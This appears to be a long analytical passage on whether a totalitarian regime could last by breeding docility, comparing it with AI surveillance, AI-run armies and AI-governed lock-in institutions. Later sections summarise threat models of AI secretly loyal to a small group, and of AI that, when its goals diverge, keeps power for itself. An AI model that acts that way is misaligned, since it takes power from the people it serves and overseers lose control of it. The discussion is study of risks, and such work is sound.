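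With ten embryos, the selection intensity i is 1.54. A score that explains 2% of the variance has r = √0.02 = 0.14 and gives a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, which would move an average child from the 50th to the 56th percentile. A score that explains 20% gives a gain of 0.49 standard deviations, which would move the child to about the 69th percentile. Few couples get ten usable embryos from one round of IVF, and with five the 2% score yields only 0.12 standard deviations. If a state produced a hundred embryos per couple, the same score would still yield only 0.25.

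The calculation is different when the state screens adults for the party, because it is comparing unrelated people and can reject as many as it likes. Suppose the reformers are the most independent-minded fifth of candidates, and the party rejects the half with the least docile scores. A score that explains 2% of the variation in docility would catch about 58% of the reformers, compared with 50% by chance. This was the weaker test in the succession example, and it barely helped the regime.

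| Variance explained | Where the figure comes from | Gain from the best of ten embryos (standard deviations) | Reformers caught by rejecting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Score for conscientiousness | 0.11 | 56% |
| 2% | Scores for neuroticism, extraversion and openness | 0.15 | 58% |
| 3% | Score for agreeableness | 0.19 | 60% |
| 10% | Roughly all common variants, for a typical personality trait | 0.34 | 68% |
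| 16.4% | Score for cognitive ability | 0.44 | 73% |
| 20% | Assumed | 0.49 | 75% |
| 32% | All the genetic variance in RWA in the Norwegian twins | 0.62 | 82% |

The embryo column assumes that each score works as well between siblings as between strangers, so it is probably too generous for cognitive ability.

The stronger test in the succession example caught 80% of reformers and wrongly rejected 20% of loyalists. To match it, a score would have to explain about 60% of the variance. That is more than the heritability of RWA in either the Norwegian or the American study, so a DNA test alone could not do it. A perfect DNA test could still catch 80% of reformers if the party was willing to turn away half of its candidates, but today's scores are much less accurate than that.

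In 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering IVF patients genetic scores for intelligence alongside disease risks. Neither advertised a score for obedience. An obedience score would use the same method, but nobody has collected the data needed to make a good one.

### The Siberian foxes

Breeders changed animals' temperament long before anyone could read DNA. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Experimenters offered food to each pup while trying to stroke it, repeated the test every month, and graded the animal when it was seven or eight months old. Only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females went on to breed. The keepers did not train the foxes, so that any change would come from breeding.

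Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, described the results in 1999. By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human contact that the team added a new top grade, "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. After about 40 years and 45,000 foxes, the share was 70–80%.

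The foxes became tamer about as fast as theory predicts. The breeder's equation is R = h²S, where R is the change in the average per generation, h² is the heritability, and S is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's. Trut estimated the heritability of the foxes' reaction to people at about 35%. With selection as strict as Belyaev's, S is about 1.7 standard deviations, so the average should shift by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

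The heritability of RWA in Norway is about the same. If a state allowed only the most obedient fifth of people to have children, S would be 1.4 and average obedience would rise by about 0.45 standard deviations per generation. For now, that is three times what embryo selection would achieve with a score that explains 2% of the variance, and it needs no genetic test. So Caplan's breeding scenario doesn't really depend on better genetics.

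Unlike Belyaev's foxes, people would quickly learn to fake obedience if their right to have children depended on it. Foxes also breed at a year old, while thirty human generations would take around 750 years. Belyaev had a head start too, because his first foxes came from stock that had lived on farms for decades. And tameness in a fox means a lack of fear and a liking for human company, which is not the same as obedience and is even less like believing in an ideology.

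### Upbringing instead of genes

A regime that wanted quick results would probably gain more from controlling how children are raised than from selecting embryos. If the shared environment explains 30% of the variance in RWA, as in Norway, then a home one standard deviation more conformist than average should raise a child's RWA by √0.30, or about 0.55 standard deviations. That is more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 2% of the variance. Controlling upbringing would also affect every child at once, and Caplan's state orphanages could go well beyond the range of Norwegian homes. But in the study by McCourt and colleagues, the features of the home that psychologists had measured made no difference to the adoptees, and nobody knows which parts of an upbringing a state would have to copy.

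Schooling may work against selection for docility. *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 1,284 Norwegian twins that looked at why people with more education score lower on right-wing authoritarianism. Shared upbringing explained 47% of the link and genes perhaps 25%, though the genetic share was not statistically significant. The remaining 28% is consistent with education itself making people less authoritarian. A state that needs engineers and administrators has to educate them, and in Norway at least, education seems to make people slightly less inclined to obey. But Norwegian schools encourage independent thought, and a totalitarian state would teach differently.

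The Soviet Union taught its ideology for seventy years, yet the generation of Gorbachev, which went through its schools and youth organisations, still produced leaders who no longer believed in it. This failure of upbringing alone is the best argument for a regime to add genetic selection to its methods. But those leaders also knew how people lived in the West, and a genetic programme would have had to overcome the influence of that knowledge too.

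## Lock-in, surveillance and AI in later work

Breeding people for docility would take generations, and today's genetic scores would help only a little. Writers who took up Caplan's question after 2008 mostly left genes out. They kept his account of why totalitarian regimes end and asked whether surveillance and AI could remove the weaknesses he identified sooner.

### What later writers kept and dropped

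In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) described an unrecoverable dystopia as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In a passage that 80,000 Hours quoted in its first profile of the problem (2022), he took the regimes of Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can keep extreme control over its citizens while growing into an imperial superpower. He doubted that either regime had the means to make its rule last, but thought AI might provide them by monitoring everything that happens in public places and online.

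Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. The technologies he named were lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, physical sensors and people's digital traces. He feared that they would shift power from the public to elites and leaders, and that democracies might slide into totalitarian rule as a result. He does not discuss heredity in this passage either.

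The 2022 profile by 80,000 Hours follows Caplan most closely. It adopts his account of succession and his concerns about world government and longer-lived rulers, but not his genetic test. The longer profile that 80,000 Hours published in 2024 mentions genetic screening only in a footnote that quotes Caplan's probabilities.

Those probabilities suggest that the omission weakens the argument only a little. Caplan's estimate is about three times as high under extensive government regulation of screening as under parental control, but the number of countries affects it far more. He puts the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 0.1% if that number does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one.

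The 2022 profile does discuss a close substitute for the genetic test. 80,000 Hours suggested that machine learning or brain imaging might greatly improve lie detection, which could help a regime avoid hiring anyone who isn't a "true believer". A lie detector would test what an official believes now, whereas a genome gives at best a weak hint of what the official may come to believe. The regime could also repeat the lie detector test.

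In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 candidates are secret reformers. If a lie detector catches half of the reformers and wrongly flags a tenth of the loyalists, one round leaves 100 reformers and 720 loyalists, which gives a regime with a single ruler about a 27% chance of surviving ten successions. Three rounds leave 25 reformers and 583 loyalists, and the chance rises to about 66%, higher than with the stronger genetic test. This generously assumes that the machine's errors are independent between rounds, when someone who has learned to beat it once will probably beat it again. The screening would also miss officials who lose faith only after reaching the top, because they were still loyal when tested.

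### If people came to like it

Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by whether their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everybody else, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, although it lacks most of what could make it valuable. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have, but nobody can leave it without the cooperation of others.

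Caplan's breeding scenario would start as an enforced dystopia and become a desired one if the breeding worked. Because selection changes a trait slowly, the regime would probably spend centuries between the two, with a growing number of contented subjects and a police force to control the rest.

Caplan would call the result hellish even if the people were happy. He told Wiblin and Harris that a utilitarian can object to totalitarian rule because it makes people very unhappy, but that anyone who is "not a philistine" can also object when the people are happy, because their rulers have crushed the meaning out of their lives.

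Someone who thinks that only happiness matters can't easily agree. If breeding really made people content, that person could object to the violence used to achieve it, or to the loss of still happier futures, but not to the contented lives themselves. Ord judges the result by what humanity could have become, which gives a different reason to call it a catastrophe. The subjects' approval would count for little on this view, because the rulers had selected people who would approve.

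Ord counts entering a bad state as an existential catastrophe if it costs humanity almost all its potential, even if the state doesn't last forever. If all the chances of a good future are still there when the regime ends, he calls the period a "dark age" instead. Caplan's thousand-year government could be either, and which one it is might depend on whether it bred its people for docility. When a surveillance state falls, its people still have the dispositions they were born with. But if a state had bred its people for docility over many centuries, their docility would outlast the government and make things easier for the next would-be tyrant.

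### Surveillance that finds dissent

AI surveillance weakens organised resistance because cameras and monitoring software can identify people who meet, plan or complain. A state can use these tools as soon as it installs them.

Wiblin asked Caplan whether cheap mass surveillance could keep a government stable for a long time. Caplan thought it could, if the government was willing to back it with threats, such as prison or just a ruined credit score. Wiblin also described China's social credit system as one that ranks people partly by loyalty to the state. Caplan guessed that such a system would be about "25% worse" than what totalitarian regimes already do. North Korea has long sorted its people by perceived loyalty, and a person's place depends heavily on their parents and grandparents, so it already screens people by descent without DNA tests. A score based on conduct would make it easier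 to move up or down than in North Korea's system.

Caplan believed China had liberalised, and he thought the system was a bigger step in a bad direction there. He would worry less if private firms could publish competing ratings that ignored politics, because an employer or lender mostly wants to know whether somebody is reliable. He thought it would be "pretty scary" if a government seriously tried to stamp out those alternatives.

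Some evidence suggests that AI surveillance reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether these purchases reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, because some conditions make people more likely to protest. Where local governments had already invested heavily in the technology, the same weather led to less unrest. This evidence is indirect, since a place that buys many cameras may also be suppressing protest in other ways.

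Even if the effect is real, it concerns street protests, and Caplan thinks popular revolt was never much of a threat to dictators. By his reasoning, surveillance of the elite would matter more, but it would miss a sceptic who kept quiet for thirty years. It also can't stop a reformer who has already reached the top, because the new ruler controls the surveillance. Gorbachev inherited one of the largest secret police forces in the world and did not use it as Stalin would have.

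Technology can also help the regime's opponents. Ord mentions the internet and encrypted messages, and thinks the two sides might stay in balance or the advantage might shift towards freedom. In its 2024 profile, 80,000 Hours recommends work on technologies that protect individuals more than they help aggressors, an approach that the technologist Vitalik Buterin calls defensive accelerationism. It admits that there are few good candidates and that some could backfire. Cybersecurity tools, for example, might help a totalitarian state block other countries' attempts to disrupt dangerous AI development on its territory. If the Chinese findings hold up, facial recognition has so far helped the authorities more than the protesters. Encryption would help a protest movement more than a lone doubter in the party leadership, because the doubter has no allies to communicate with.

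### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A dictator needs other people to carry out orders. 80,000 Hours points out that military leaders have occasionally resisted orders they thought unjust, and that autonomous weapons would undermine this kind of resistance.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) distinguishes rebellions that a regime's essential supporters start or allow from rebellions that succeed despite their resistance. If loyal AI systems did the work of the army and the security services, there would be no human supporters left to change sides. Rebels would then have to overpower the regime, which might be hopeless if it controlled most of the weapons and the economy. Coups and revolutions from within have brought down many states, so automation would protect a ruler against a common danger.

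*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly commission AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone with access to the development process could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which might pass them on to the later systems they help design. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AI that is best at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. In each case the group can do without the thousands of people whose cooperation a coup used to require.

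A ruler with such an army would have much less need for the docile population that Caplan's regime breeds. The ruler could also act sooner, without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

But automation would not stop a reformer from inheriting the regime, and it might make reform easier. In the earlier calculation, with no test for reformers, a committee of five had a 55% chance of keeping the regime going through ten successions, compared with 11% for a single ruler. Replacing officials with obedient machines makes a regime more like one with a single ruler, because a successor who wanted to dismantle it would face nobody able to object. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe also endanger dictators, since an army of machines may be loyal to whoever programmed it.

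### A ruler's goals after death

A regime that no longer depended on successors could avoid this problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make this technically feasible. People could build an institution out of AI systems and give it goals and the means to defend itself. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, it could pursue those goals for at least millions of years. They do not predict that anyone will build one.

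The goals first have to survive as information. Written instructions are too thin, because nobody can ask a dead author about a case the text does not cover. An AI system trained on the ruler's views could judge new cases, and so might an emulation of the ruler's brain. Digital error correction would then protect the stored system from small faults in the hardware. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the data and go by the majority. If each of three copies has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is

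3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 1%, this is about 0.03%, and with five copies it drops to about 0.001%. The institution would have to repair damaged copies before more errors built up, and keep copies in different places so that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

Heredity is a much worse way to preserve a design. Each parent passes on half of their genes in a new combination, so a breeding programme must keep selecting in every generation. Over hundreds of generations, any inherited talent for getting round the rules would also tend to spread if it helped people have more children.

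An AI system that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning might change its goals even if the original goals are stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Less-informed copies could supervise those that had learned more. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' judgement, the institution could block all contact with it, and in the extreme it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

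That extreme raises Caplan's totalitarian dilemma again, because a regime that stops learning is safe only if no rival can overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume an institution that already dominates the world. Unlike genetic screening, AI might also help to create that dominance. 80,000 Hours suggests that a state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them into giving way.

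The institution would not need to be perfectly stable from the start, because it could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. A regime that still wanted to breed its people for docility could use AI in this way to protect the programme during its first sixty years, when leaders born before it began could cancel it.

| Method | Check on tyranny that it weakens | How soon it could work | Main ways it could fail |
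|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic screening | Reformers who rise through the party | At once for adult candidates, about sixty years for leaders bred by the state | Scores predict too little; conformists may be poor rulers |
| AI surveillance | Organised dissent | Within months | Silent sceptics escape it; a reformer can inherit it |
| AI soldiers and officials | Refusal of orders, and coups | As soon as AI can do the work | The AI obeys someone else; a reforming ruler meets no opposition |
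| AI that governs after the ruler's death | Succession | After AGI, and only with reliable control of it | Its goals drift, or never matched the ruler's |

### Whether the AI would obey

A dictator who hands over the army to AI has to be sure it will do what he wants. Finnveden and colleagues accept that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but they expect the problem to be easier for a regime that wants to be permanent than for AI developers in general. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and its values would only have to be close to the ruler's. A dominant regime could also ban competing systems, which would leave it free to use slow and expensive testing methods.

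This is plausible for a regime that already rules the world, but less so for one still trying to. Most people would oppose the attempt, so the plotters could recruit few people to check the AI, and they would have to trust it with great power when they understood it least. If its goals differed from theirs, it could keep the power for itself, which would leave people no freer than under a dictator. Finnveden and colleagues think a general failure to control AI would probably end with AI systems in charge.

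Caplan does not share later writers' concern about AI. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he called it strange to worry about AI risk or engineered pandemics when nuclear weapons already exist. He classed these dangers with other fanciful ideas that have gripped people throughout history, such as human flight, which came true, and immortality and invisibility, which did not. He said he would change his mind a lot if a prediction market gave a 10% chance of very serious AI risk.

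His scepticism was about AI as a threat to humanity in general, and it hardly applies to facial recognition, which governments already buy. It is also hard to reconcile with his own chapter, which he described to Wiblin and Harris as his "most science-fiction-y essay". If fanciful scenarios as a class should be considered unlikely, that includes a state that breeds loyal citizens in test tubes.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

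80,000 Hours roughly estimated in 2024 that the risk of stable totalitarianism over about the next century is about 0.3%. It multiplied a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, will make permanent entrenchment possible by a 25% chance that a leader or group will then try to use it and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed.

The result depends heavily on the last figure, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance were 20%, the total would be 1.25%. 80,000 Hours describes all three numbers as very uncertain, and says the last is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore already assumes some resistance, so its low value doesn't show that resistance is unnecessary.

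This estimate and Caplan's 5% over a thousand years are for different risks, although Caplan's works out at roughly 0.5% per century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure. Caplan requires a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, and he counts every way of getting one, including a political union that needs no new technology. 80,000 Hours counts only indefinite rule entrenched through new technology, but it includes a scenario in which a single large country falls under such rule while the rest of the world stays free. In 2022 it called the risk much lower than Caplan's 5% because, it said, most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual, but Caplan's figure requires only a thousand years. Spreading the risk evenly over ten centuries also doesn't suit a danger that depends on AI, because most of the risk would fall in the period when one state might gain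 a decisive lead.
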